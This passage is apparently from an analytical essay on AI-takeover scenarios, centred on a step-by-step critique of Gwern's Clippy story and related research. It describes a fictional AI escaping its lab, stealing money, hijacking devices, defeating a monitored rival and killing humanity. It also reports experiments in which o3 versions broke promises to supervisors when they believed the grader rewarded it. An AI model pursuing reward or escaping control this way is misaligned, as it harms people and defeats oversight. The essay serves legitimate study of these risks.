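This calculation can also mislead in the other direction, by making an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at roughly 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky later used this as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above even. Likewise, if an AI has already copied itself out of one company and bought computing power without anyone noticing, its next theft is more likely to succeed.

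The calculation also covers only one route, and the usual defence of these scenarios is that each stands for a whole family. An AI that can't steal cryptocurrency might earn money honestly or persuade someone to give it some. How much this helps depends on what the routes have in common. Suppose there are five routes of ten steps each, every step is again 80 per cent likely, and all the routes share three steps, such as the AI wanting something that people would try to prevent. All three shared steps happen about 51 per cent of the time. Each route's other seven steps all happen about 21 per cent of the time, so if these parts are independent, at least one route's seven steps all happen about 69 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one whole route succeeds is then roughly 35 per cent, more than three times the figure for a single route. Adding more routes could not raise it above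 51 per cent, because they would all need the three shared steps.

Showing that one cryptocurrency theft wouldn't work weakens the general argument only slightly. Doubts about a step the stories share matter much more, and adding more stories doesn't answer them.

### What a concrete scenario is good for

People who doubt that an AI could take over often ask how it could happen. If they mean that it is impossible, one workable route is enough to answer them, even if it is unlikely. *That Alien Message* offers such a route to anyone who thinks that a mind without hands can't affect the physical world. The mind can pay someone to mix the vials. The route in *Prime Intellect* isn't workable because it depends on invented physics. Gwern kept to known kinds of neural networks in the Clippy story, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, which opens with the hope that it will help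 readers stretch their imagination.

Such an example works much like a sample chess game shown to a beginner who asks how a grandmaster could beat him when both start with the same pieces. The beginner's own game would go differently, but he would probably still lose, and the sample would help him see how. However, we know that grandmasters beat beginners because they have done it countless times. We have no such record for superhuman AI, so we need other arguments to judge whether it would be stronger than us.

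Writing a scenario out in full also lets other people check it. In the comments on *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, a reader who already knew many of the papers it cites read the opening several times and still couldn't construct a version of HQU that fitted all the facts given. A vaguer story would have hidden the difficulty. *What failure looks like* has so few details that there are few probabilities to multiply together, but it is also hard to say which events would prove it wrong.

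The same readers argued about whether Gwern's many links to real research were helpful or misleading. One called them a "Gish gallop", a debating tactic in which a speaker makes more claims than an opponent can answer. Another replied that the links supported successive steps of a single argument, which is what a complicated argument needs. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought the accusation unfair, but he would have welcomed a criticism based on checking a few of the references. If they didn't support the story, he argued, its realism would be a "dishonest magic trick" and made-up jargon would have been better. This seems the right test, because references make a story feel more likely whether or not they support it, and most readers will never open them.

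Vivid scenarios can also put people off the subject. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, wrote in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) that the argument for AI doom sounds like dystopian science fiction. He said that, as a result, many reasonable researchers he talks to also dismiss other risks that don't.

### How far fiction shaped the community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. Its four main subjects are the community's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. It does not focus on fiction, although several of these stories circulated on the same forums. Most of the evidence for fiction's influence comes from what community members have written about themselves.

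Yudkowsky's essay includes an embarrassing example of his own. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone argued that Vinge didn't seem to expect much from connecting brains to computers, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, wasn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky objected indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was using events in a novel to defend a forecast. He already knew the fallacy well, so others in these discussions probably made the same mistake without noticing.

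Theory also influenced fiction. Vinge argued for the singularity in essays as well as novels, and Iceman wrote *Friendship is Optimal* partly to draw attention to AI safety. A reader who finds fast takeoff in a novel, an essay and a piece of fan fiction may think that three independent sources agree, when all three may derive from the same few arguments.

Iceman has since rejected those arguments. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman told frightened readers not to worry, denied that the story had predicted anything, and dismissed the seed AI scenario altogether. Iceman also asked whether anyone who looked at how neural networks learn, without having heard of "alignment", would guess that training creates a hidden agent with its own goals. Iceman remains proud of the story as a setting for other writers. An author's change of mind is no better evidence about AI than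 the plot was. For the technical case, Iceman refers readers to two essays, including Quintin Pope's reply to Yudkowsky.

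## What happens in the Clippy story, step by step?

Gwern first posted the Clippy story as a reply in an online discussion thread, then gave it its own page in March 2022. In the comments on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Gwern asked whether the page should show the text twice, first without links and then with all of them. Readers might dismiss the first version as made-up technobabble, then follow the links in the second and find that the odd details came from real research. One reader guessed that ten people would skim for every one who read both versions. Gwern settled on a "reader mode", which hides the links until the reader points at them and turns off at the end of the page, where about 250 references are listed. The site's newsletter, *March 2022 News* (2022), lists this mode together with the story.

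The story's headings track time: one second, one minute, one hour, one day, one week and one month. Headings for one year, one decade and one century follow, but those sections are empty.

### The first hour

A reviewer has asked the MoogleBook researcher to add error bars to a paper on evolutionary search, because a few of his earlier runs scored far better than the rest. He thinks the concern is silly, but he starts another run of HQU to get the data. That run produces a far more extreme outlier than the ones that bothered the reviewer.

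HQU's evolutionary search works on whole learning programs. It starts with random combinations of basic chip operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, and tests the resulting programs on a large family of simulated games. It then makes variants of the programs that earn more reward, tests those, and repeats. The search eventually reinvents neural networks and then the usual way of training them, which adjusts each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Gwern considers this feasible because about 1,000 bits can describe a good network design. There are far too many descriptions of that length to try them all, so the search can succeed only if partly right designs score better than hopeless ones, which lets it improve in small steps.

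The search rewards the ability to learn, so HQU is an example of meta-learning. The games change at random, and memorising one maze doesn't help when the next has different walls, so a program does better with a good method for exploring any maze. HQU moves on to web pages, programming contests and team games, and finds that the same strategy of taking control of the environment and adapting along the way works on most problems.

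HQU also keeps what it has learned after a task ends, as changes to its network's connections, so an idea from one web page can influence everything it does afterwards. Gwern contrasts this with the systems of the early 2020s, which discarded such changes at the end of each task.

All this fits into one night because thousands of chips can work on it together. A network usually processes a batch of examples before each adjustment. If the examples are very similar, larger batches soon stop helping because the extra examples are repetitive. HQU's tasks are so varied that enormous batches remain useful, so 4,096 chips can give it years of experience in less than a day.

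The run is small enough to avoid regulation. Under an agreement called the Taipei Entente, any run above 50,000 petaflop-days (about 4 × 10^24 calculations) needs a month's notice and the approval of an ethics board. The limit is meant to prevent a repeat of an earlier incident with an AI named FluttershAI, which apparently used more than 75,000 petaflop-days. But the limit counts only the computing in the run itself. HQU also uses datasets and components that took a great deal of other computing to produce, so it can be more capable than its own total suggests.

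### A jump hidden in the average

At some point, HQU makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the advantage compounds. Gwern never settles on a cause but suggests several, including a single useful line of code, a repaired memory fault, a defective chip that gives HQU too many resources, and an old design that people abandoned too early.

At three in the morning, HQU suddenly "groks" a group of tasks. Grokking is a real effect in which a network that has already memorised its training examples learns the rule behind them after much further training. HQU already had perfect scores on these tasks, so nobody could tell from the scores that it was now solving them in a different way.

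The researcher's graphs would have hidden even a large improvement on a few tasks, because they average over everything HQU does. Suppose a graph shows the success rate across 1,000 tasks and normally varies by about a percentage point. If HQU goes from 20 to 100 per cent on ten of those tasks, the average rises by only 0.8 points. Someone watching the screen all night would probably have seen nothing unusual.

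HQU has gained the concept of being an agent in a world. Until then it had predicted games, web pages and other agents without modeling itself. Modeling itself makes its predictions simpler, because it can now explain many separate facts with the single idea that somebody is giving it an endless series of tasks and grading each one. It also works out that the grader is software running on computers like its own, and it has already learned to manipulate software. Researchers in the story had expected this kind of self-model only in systems at least 100 times larger. Another division of MoogleBook has found that it can appear much earlier, but the researcher hasn't read that division's paper.

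### How HQU comes to act as Clippy

Nobody gives HQU a hostile goal. It starts to act as Clippy through a series of small steps, most of which are part of its ordinary work of predicting text and estimating rewards:

1. HQU is practising on web text when it reaches an old page about an AI named Clippy, which behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its makers. MoogleBook filters its training text for sensitive terms, but "paperclip" is apparently not on the list.
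2. To predict what Clippy will say next, HQU works out what Clippy wants and how it would act. It also tries to infer the true state of the world, since that helps with prediction too.
3. HQU notices that its own history is just what it would expect of an AI like Clippy: a long series of random tasks, with improvised fixes instead of a real solution to alignment. The idea "I am Clippy" improves its predictions, so it keeps the idea. Because the page is fiction, it gives this a probability of about 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000.
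4. In a later session, HQU reads a review of a game about paperclips and imagines how Clippy's plan would end. Clippy seizes the computers that set its reward, raises the number and takes over the world so that nobody can interfere. HQU estimates that this would bring far more reward than it has ever received.
5. The estimate shifts HQU's choices slightly towards things Clippy would do, such as learning to break into computers.
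6. HQU observes the shift and takes it as further evidence that it is Clippy.

The fourth and fifth steps depend on multiplying a small probability by a huge reward. Suppose HQU can earn 1 unit by doing its task properly, while Clippy's plan would earn a billion units if HQU is Clippy and nothing if it isn't. If the chance that HQU is Clippy is one in 100,000, the plan is still worth 10,000 units on average, so HQU doesn't have to think it is likely to be Clippy. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Someone who always maximises expected value can end up chasing any prize that is large enough, however improbable.

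The sixth step applies Bayes' rule, under which evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely. Suppose HQU puts the probability that it is a Clippy at 0.1 per cent, then notices itself doing something 50 times more likely for a Clippy than for any other AI. The probability rises to about 5 per cent. A second observation of the same strength raises it to about 71 per cent.

In the story, the probability HQU gives to being Clippy reaches 0.1 per cent and then climbs by "1 log odds" an hour. If Gwern means natural logarithms, the odds multiply by about 2.7 every hour, and the probability would take nearly seven hours to reach 50 per cent. HQU breaks out while the researcher is still asleep, so it may well act before then.

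The error is to treat the two observations as independent evidence. HQU behaves like Clippy because it has been considering the idea that it is Clippy, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it was beforehand. A person can make the same mistake by reading about insomnia, lying awake worrying about it, and taking the bad night as proof. The worry was baseless at first, but it did keep the person awake. In the same way, HQU becomes dangerous because it concludes, for bad reasons, that it is dangerous.

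In the last step, HQU predicts that Clippy would break into another computer and escape, which a safe AI would not do. If HQU saw itself do this, it would be almost certain that it was Clippy, and therefore that an enormous reward was within reach. Judging an action by what it would reveal about oneself is characteristic of evidential decision theory, which critics say favors actions that are evidence of good outcomes over actions that cause them.

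HQU takes its behaviour as a sign that it is Clippy rather than another AI, such as FluttershAI or Celest-A.I. One commenter proposed filling the internet with stories about friendly AI for systems like HQU to identify with. Another replied that HQU settles on Clippy because Clippy's plan looks like a good way to get the reward HQU already seeks, whereas a friendly AI's complicated aims suggest few ways to get more. On this reading, HQU gets a plan from the web page more than an identity, and an AI that never confused itself with Clippy might still copy Clippy's plan. Researchers have since begun to test whether text about hostile AI can affect real models.

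### Why Clippy hurries

HQU has live internet access because MoogleBook wants an AI that can handle any website, and saved copies of sites go out of date. Models have behaved strangely before, but nothing very bad has come of it. HQU recognises that careless programmers built one site, breaks in and copies itself out. The copy is 50 terabytes, too small to set off the company's alarms. MoogleBook also has no auditors, who would have noticed that the task ran unusually long and ended with a reward of zero, an odd result for a system with near-perfect scores.

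From here on, Gwern uses the name Clippy. Clippy knows somebody trained it but can't tell whether they have seen it leave. If they have, they may find and delete its only copy at any moment. Otherwise, it could improve its chances by hiding for years or decades. It assumes its makers keep careful logs, so it decides to move fast.

Clippy's decision to rush rests on a wrong guess about a man who was asleep. Nobody has noticed anything, and Gwern calls the decision the biggest mistake Clippy ever makes, though arguably one that any rational entity would have made. Suppose that hiding works 90 per cent of the time if nobody has noticed and never if somebody has, while rushing works 60 per cent of the time either way. Rushing is then better only if the chance that somebody has noticed is above one in three. Clippy thinks the chance is much lower, since it is still running. Rushing would therefore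 make sense only if it were nearly as safe as hiding, or if the delay itself were very harmful. The AI in Bostrom's scenario prepares in secret until it is ready, and Clippy could have done the same, so the speed of the takeoff in this story is partly the AI's choice.

### From one machine to a billion

Readers have challenged the events of the following week in detail, and *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* calls every step impossible. On Friday, Clippy exploits a flaw in a new cryptocurrency to create coins for itself. The coin's developers work this out on Saturday, but by then Clippy has sold the coins and is renting computers under false identities. By Sunday it is spending $50 million an hour, so its several hundred million dollars will last less than a day.

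The rented machines exchange data too slowly to train a large new model together, but they are good for search. Before it acts, Clippy can now try out many sequences of moves in its own model of the world and pick the best. Gwern's rule of thumb is that ten times the computing adds about 200 points on the Elo scale, the rating scale used in chess. That raises an even chance of winning to about 76 per cent. Clippy has more than 100 times as much computing as before, which raises the chance to about 91 per cent. The gains shrink with each tenfold increase, as Thorstad would expect, but Clippy can make several such increases at once.

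Clippy uses the search to find an unknown flaw in widely used software, and spreads to about a billion devices. On Monday, many of its copies go online to discredit and distract the security researchers who have started to study the infection. Others practise in simulated worlds. With a billion devices each running at about normal speed, Clippy gathers a billion seconds of experience every second, or nearly 32 years. This is less useful than 32 years of practice by a single learner, because each copy gains only one second of experience. The copies have to combine what they learn, and each exchange takes several hours.

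Bracketed passages throughout the story follow the researcher. He wakes in the night worried about a setting, tells himself that no one will blame him and goes back to sleep. On Sunday he learns that a conference has accepted one of his papers and that a theft has wiped out his cryptocurrency. On Monday he plans to finish some remaining work on the paper but gets into a political argument online, and his colleagues aren't getting much done either. He never connects any of this with his own experiment.

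### LevAIthan

Clippy's one serious rival is LevAIthan, a government system in a national laboratory, about 100 times the size of HQU's run. Its builders have taken great care to make it safe. They split it into many smaller models, each less capable than a person, which may communicate only in English or in computer code that people can read. To stop the models from developing a secret code, the builders keep replacing some of them at random with humans or with older models that no longer learn. These replacements would not understand a hidden message.

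These precautions also slow LevAIthan down. The small models run at full speed on their own, but the system reaches its full ability only when they work together, and then people have to check their conclusions. If one conclusion needs 500 human checks of a minute each, the checks alone take more than eight hours, however fast the chips are.

LevAIthan is the first to notice Clippy. It sees strange patterns in financial markets and on social media, and spends most of Monday combining the evidence. In its final summary, it tells the managers to push the big red button now. They lack the authority to push it and must rule out a false alarm before telling their superiors, so they rerun the whole analysis and begin auditing gigabytes of intermediate results. Clippy has anticipated LevAIthan and attacks the building during the second run. Fire and a power cut trigger LevAIthan's own emergency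 devices, which permanently sever its cables.

The safety method itself works. LevAIthan never turns on its makers, it recognises the threat, and it gives the right advice. The delay comes partly from the checks inside the system and partly from the managers, who take time to verify a correct warning. Lawrence and the officials in *Prime Intellect* also see the danger and lose their chance by hesitating, but LevAIthan's managers are following a sensible procedure, since shutting everything down whenever the AI raised an alarm would cause problems too.

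### The second Clippy

On Tuesday, Clippy captures an experimental supercomputer to use as a headquarters and starts training a much larger model from scratch on most of its other devices. With ordinary methods, the training would take decades, and people would shut the network down before it finished. But Clippy has by now done more research on training than the whole human field, and it has found a method that needs more resources at the start but is more efficient at very large scale. This method cuts the training time to days.

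On Wednesday, a few people realise that an AI is loose on a huge scale. On Thursday, the better-organised parts of the internet carry out old plans to disconnect, which cripples law-abiding companies and leaves Clippy mostly intact. The new model, Clippy2, is ready the same day.

Gwern gives figures for how much computing this took. HQU used 4,096 chips for one day, and each chip was equal to at least eight ordinary devices, which makes at least 32,768 device-days. Clippy has about a billion devices and can use half of them for research. Over seven days, that is 3.5 billion device-days, or about 107,000 times as much as HQU, which Gwern rounds to 100,000. Clippy reached a billion devices only on Sunday, so five days would be a fairer count, which gives about 76,000 times as much. The largest earlier run, LevAIthan, was about 100 times HQU's size, so Clippy has used about 1,000 times as much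 computing as LevAIthan.

Gwern then writes that humanity has done about 10 per cent of all the computing ever spent on the largest AI runs, and Clippy the other 90. This doesn't fit the story's other figures. The size of the largest runs doubles every 18 months, so if the latest record run used 1 unit, the one before it used a half, the one before that a quarter, and so on, which adds up to about 2 units. Clippy has used 1,000 units, or 99.8 per cent of the total. Its share would be 90 per cent if humanity had carried out about 110 runs as large as LevAIthan, but nothing in the story suggests that. The slip makes Clippy's lead look smaller than it is but doesn't affect the plot.

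The estimate of how much smarter all this computing makes Clippy2 is looser. Gwern takes the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 7, and calls Clippy2 "7× smarter" in some absolute sense. Base 10 would have given 3, and base 2 about 10. But any logarithm implies steeply diminishing returns, so the story doesn't assume that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. Clippy2 matches or beats the best human brains at almost everything after an enormous increase in computing and a modest increase in "smartness". A thousand copies of it can then work separately or together.

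Gwern interrupts the story here to assure readers that Clippy2 doesn't really think or plan. It only "fake-plans" and takes "fake-actions", although the deaths are real. When a reader asked whether this passage was serious, Gwern said it mocked people who insist that AI can never "really" do something. Gwern argued that if an AI can run fleets of drones without being conscious, its lack of consciousness doesn't matter for safety.

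In the "1 Month" section, Clippy has already dealt with humanity, partly with tiny self-copying machines, and its computers on Earth are safe. It believes the rest of the universe is empty but can't be completely sure, and the possible rewards are astronomical, so the remaining long-range missiles launch. HQU became Clippy, and Clippy then decided to hurry, through the same reasoning, in which a small doubt is multiplied by a vast reward.

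### What became of the seed AI

The story follows the same outline as the early writing about seed AI, in which a single AI gets far ahead of the others. Here that happens after a lucky jump on a night when nobody is watching. Yudkowsky had worried about this kind of accident when he wrote about Eurisko, and Gwern's researcher is as untroubled as Lenat, who built Eurisko, was.

HQU improves differently from the seed AI Yudkowsky described. He wanted people to design the parts of a mind by hand, but nobody designs HQU's parts. Tools meant to find recognisable concepts in its network return plausible labels but leave much of its activity unexplained. Its decisive improvement comes from random variation, the method Yudkowsky had rejected.

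Clippy also gets more computing power before it improves its software. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to rewrite its software first and buy computing time only afterward. Clippy spends its first three days stealing money and taking over computers, and its 100,000-fold increase in computing comes entirely from other people's hardware. It then turns to better training methods and builds Clippy2.

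This step raises the problem of how an AI's goals survive a redesign, which *Creating Friendly AI* discusses at length. Clippy trains Clippy2 from scratch, so its successor will share its goal only if Clippy can instill it. MoogleBook's failure to instill the goal it intended in HQU started the disaster. Gwern doesn't explain how Clippy succeeds. If Clippy2 instead pursues only a high reward of its own, Clippy has spent the week building a replacement that doesn't share its goal.

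## Do the steps of the story hold up?

Readers began to criticize the Clippy story as soon as it appeared in 2022. They doubted that HQU could exist as described, that training would make it want reward, and that it could run on other people's computers. They also asked why nobody else had already taken the money and exploited the software flaws it depends on, and how it could maintain its power supply after killing everyone. Many of these arguments relied on guesses about AI that people can now compare with four years of progress.

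### HQU's design

In a long comment under *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, one reader asked how HQU could build up a detailed picture of the world if it kept having to start again. Each program in HQU's evolutionary search learns by working through a series of tasks, and in many real systems of this kind, the program loses what it has learned when the series ends.

The story does have an answer, because HQU stores what it learns as lasting changes to its network. But the reader also worried about how much computing the search would take. Evolutionary search needs a huge number of trials even for easy problems, and here each trial is a whole course of training. HQU has 4,096 chips for a day, or about 98,000 chip-hours. If a program needs one chip for an hour to show how well it learns, the run can try at most 98,000 programs, with no time left to train the winner. The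 chips in the story may be so fast that this doesn't matter, but then the reader wanted to know why slightly simpler AIs, which could use more of that computing for learning, hadn't already taken over the world.

The reader also saw no reason why the jump at 3 a.m. had to be grokking, since any other sudden gain would have worked in the story.

Companies have since built very capable AI without solving this puzzle. They usually train one large network to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many kinds of tasks and the behavior that earned a reward is strengthened. This doesn't require an evolutionary search to discover how to learn. HQU's exact design is as obscure as it was in 2022, but the later steps need only a single network that is good at a wide range of tasks, and such networks now exist.

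### One of the links

When readers argued about the story's many links, a commenter called LGS checked the one behind the phrase "learning implicit tree search à la MuZero". Tree search means trying out sequences of moves in advance. Implicit search would happen inside the network, without a separate routine. But MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, uses a separate search routine that its programmers wrote, so LGS thought the link was misleading.

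Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that MuZero's network learns to predict what the search routine will recommend, so it might also learn to search internally. LGS answered that the paper gave no evidence of this, and offered to reconsider if the network could beat humans at Go without the search routine.

Better evidence came later, from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied a strong network playing without a search routine. In positions selected for the study, they could use the network's internal numbers to predict with 92 per cent accuracy the move it would make two turns later. Gwern's claim about what networks can learn was therefore reasonable, though LGS was right that the link did not establish it.

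### Does training make an AI want reward?

In the story, HQU takes over the world to get a higher reward. A commenter in 2022 couldn't see why it would want a higher reward. Training strengthens whatever an AI was doing when it earned a reward, which is different from giving it a desire for reward.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made this case at length a few months later in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot is probably processing what it sees and deciding how to grab the rubbish. Training strengthens those computations. If the robot has never thought about the button or tried to press it, training has no such thought to strengthen. Turner did not rule out an AI that wants reward, but he thought people shouldn't assume training produces one.

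The argument applies less directly to HQU than to Turner's robot, because HQU compares plans by their estimated reward and so can favour a plan it has never tried if the estimate is high enough. However, HQU's training included no information about what a takeover would be worth, so its estimate would not necessarily be high.

Another reader, jbash, pointed out that standard computer arithmetic includes a value for infinity, so an AI that controlled its own reward could set it to infinity and have nothing more to gain. acgt added that any plan with some chance of an infinite reward has an infinite expected value, so the AI would have no reason to prefer a likely plan to an unlikely one and might do nothing. Charlie Steiner suggested that HQU could avoid this problem if it predicted rewards in a number format without infinity, because it then couldn't anticipate an infinite reward.

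### Measuring the pull of the grader

It is hard to tell whether a real model seeks reward. A model that seeks a high score from its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

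They used versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leaders want, not how AIs behave, so the models had no example to imitate.

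Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore much more honest than the early one when it thought honesty would score well, and much less honest when it didn't. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

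Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the model's choices changed much less over the training run. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authority in general. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

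To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The researchers also measured two models that another group had trained to cheat. After that training, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other, which had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

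### Why the pull might grow

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They predicted that, for a fixed amount of training, more variety favours strategies that work everywhere, such as figuring out what the grader rewards.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each success makes the strategy behind it 1 per cent stronger, and that training can give a strategy at most 1,000 successes. With only one kind of task, a trick for that task and the general strategy of pleasing the grader could each grow about 21,000-fold. With ten kinds of task, each trick is useful only 100 times and grows 2.7-fold, while the general strategy can still grow 21,000-fold, so it can start out much rarer than the tricks and still come to dominate. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the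 start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate.

Training can also spread habits that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how this happens. For a trait that can be read off a model's answers, such as flattery, it says:

*change in the trait's average level = covariance of the trait with the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability*

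The covariance is positive if answers with the trait gain more than answers without it. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a round of training makes each of those answers 20 per cent more likely and each of the others 20 per cent less likely. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the answers will be flattering, whether or not anyone meant to reward flattery.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, but the model earned a reward only for the right answer. After 100 rounds of training, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. They had learned a shortcut that was useful in training, because each question had four options and a hint that was right half the time was twice as accurate as a random guess.

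### How far real models resemble HQU

Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this "Hacker Opus" cheated often and inventively when it expected a grade. On ungraded tasks, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do these things only when its instructions said a grader would score it and the grader was clearly visible.

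HQU's desire for reward extends beyond getting a good next grade to seizing the computer that sets the reward. None of these experiments shows a model doing that. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and they test its choices within a single task. Booth notes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the models that hacked a large company in 2026 were seeking better test scores, not world domination.

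Researchers also disagree about how consistent these motives are. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls current models' tendency to cheat for a good score "still somewhat incoherent". Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 experiments, points out that some of the models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 did not act like simple reward-seekers working alone. He suspects that newer models, unlike the ones he had tested, had learned to work in groups.

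Turner's argument still explains why an AI doesn't have to want reward. But the o3 results show that at least one real training run made a model somewhat more like HQU, though nobody intended it.

### Running on borrowed machines

An anonymous commenter who had written software for supercomputers thought it absurd that HQU could spread across cloud machines and run at even 1/100,000 of its original speed. The commenter argued that, because of the distance, a signal between cloud providers takes at least 100,000 times as long as one between chips in a supercomputer, which takes less than a ten-millionth of a second. The commenter also estimated that specialised chips can do some jobs 100,000 times faster than general ones.

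If this is right, the plot fails, because Clippy's devices supply about 107,000 times as much computing as HQU's original run, and a 100,000-fold slowdown would leave it with roughly the equivalent of one more HQU.

Gwern replied that people already use specialised chips for AI, and that nobody would train AI on ordinary graphics cards if better chips were 10,000 times faster. Gwern also said that training a small model on volunteers' machines had been measured to be about five times slower. That slowdown would still leave Clippy with more than 21,000 times HQU's computing power. Much of Clippy's work is also separate trials in simulated worlds, which need little communication between machines. Clippy has to train its large successor only once, so it could take over a supercomputer if the scattered machines proved too slow.

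Later work supports Gwern on the main point. Long delays matter only if machines have to keep waiting for each other. Suppose a training step takes one second and exchanging results over the internet takes a minute. Machines spend less than 2 per cent of their time computing if they exchange results after every step, but 89 per cent if they do so after every 500 steps. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers showed that eight groups of machines could train a small language model this way about as well as with constant communication.

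The method has since worked on larger models. In November 2024, Prime Intellect, a company with the same name as the AI in Williams's novel, finished training a language model with 10 billion adjustable numbers on machines on three continents. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model about seven times that size, which participants trained over the internet without needing permission to join. By the usual rule of thumb, the first run took about 6 × 10^22 calculations and the second about 5 × 10^23. The second figure is about an eighth of the limit above which HQU's makers would have needed approval, and roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI, a research group, estimates for Grok 4, a leading model from 2025.

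These projects used powerful machines whose owners had chosen to take part. Clippy mostly has phones and home computers, which are much harder to use. A copy of Clippy takes up 50 terabytes. If most of that is its neural network and each device can spare 10 gigabytes, one working copy needs 5,000 devices. If a signal had to pass through them one after another, with a delay of a twentieth of a second each time, a single pass through the neural network would take more than four minutes. Many copies could still work at once, but each would run extremely slowly. Clippy would need much smaller versions of itself for ordinary devices.

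### Why has nobody else taken the money?

The essay *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* objects mainly that Clippy seems to have no competition. If a general AI can discover how to break into a billion devices, thousands of specialised AIs should have discovered it already. Criminals would have infected the weak machines, and owners would have repaired the others. For the same reason, nobody would have left hundreds of millions of dollars in a badly designed cryptocurrency, and companies would already be using any method that could manipulate the public so easily. This argument resembles Hanson's doubt that one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

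Several readers disagreed with its account of computer security. One pointed out that a legal industry sells software flaws to governments, which have reason to keep them secret, so a flaw can remain unfixed long after someone discovers it. An AI that is good at finding flaws also may not make them easier to fix. Another reader doubted that specialised AIs would stay ahead of general ones. GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, had beaten specialised systems on many language tasks.

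The essay is more convincing about money. Clippy has to use stolen cryptocurrency to rent computers, and banks, exchanges and cloud companies check the identity of anyone making large transactions. One reader suggested that Clippy could set up a company and hire people to attend meetings. But even a reader who defended much of the story found it somewhat implausible that Clippy could spend hundreds of millions of dollars without anyone checking who it was.

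The theft also drew an objection from the anonymous commenter, who works on cryptography. The commenter wrote that the flaw in the story depends on a kind of arithmetic that no real system of that type uses, because it would be far too slow. Gwern replied that cryptocurrencies are full of astonishingly bad decisions. The commenter then named more realistic flaws that could also have let an attacker create coins, including one discovered in a real currency in 2017. The story's specific flaw is therefore doubtful, but the theft could have relied on a different one.

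Many security flaws that people had missed came to light in 2026. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the rise to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October alone than in any earlier full year. Experts had been searching Microsoft's software for decades, so the essay was wrong to assume that competition had left little to find.

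The essay also predicted that specialised AIs would find the flaws first. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is a general model. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A seven-month lead would be more than enough for the events of the story, because Clippy needs only a week.

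On the other hand, Anthropic first gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Clippy faces no such defenders in the story. Attackers also exploited only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws recorded in 2026, and this share had barely changed.

But defenders are slow to use what they learn. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, about 4 per cent of the total, and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the people responsible for the software. An AI that broke out during such a backlog would find many unfixed flaws, although defenders would know about some of them.

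### Factories and power

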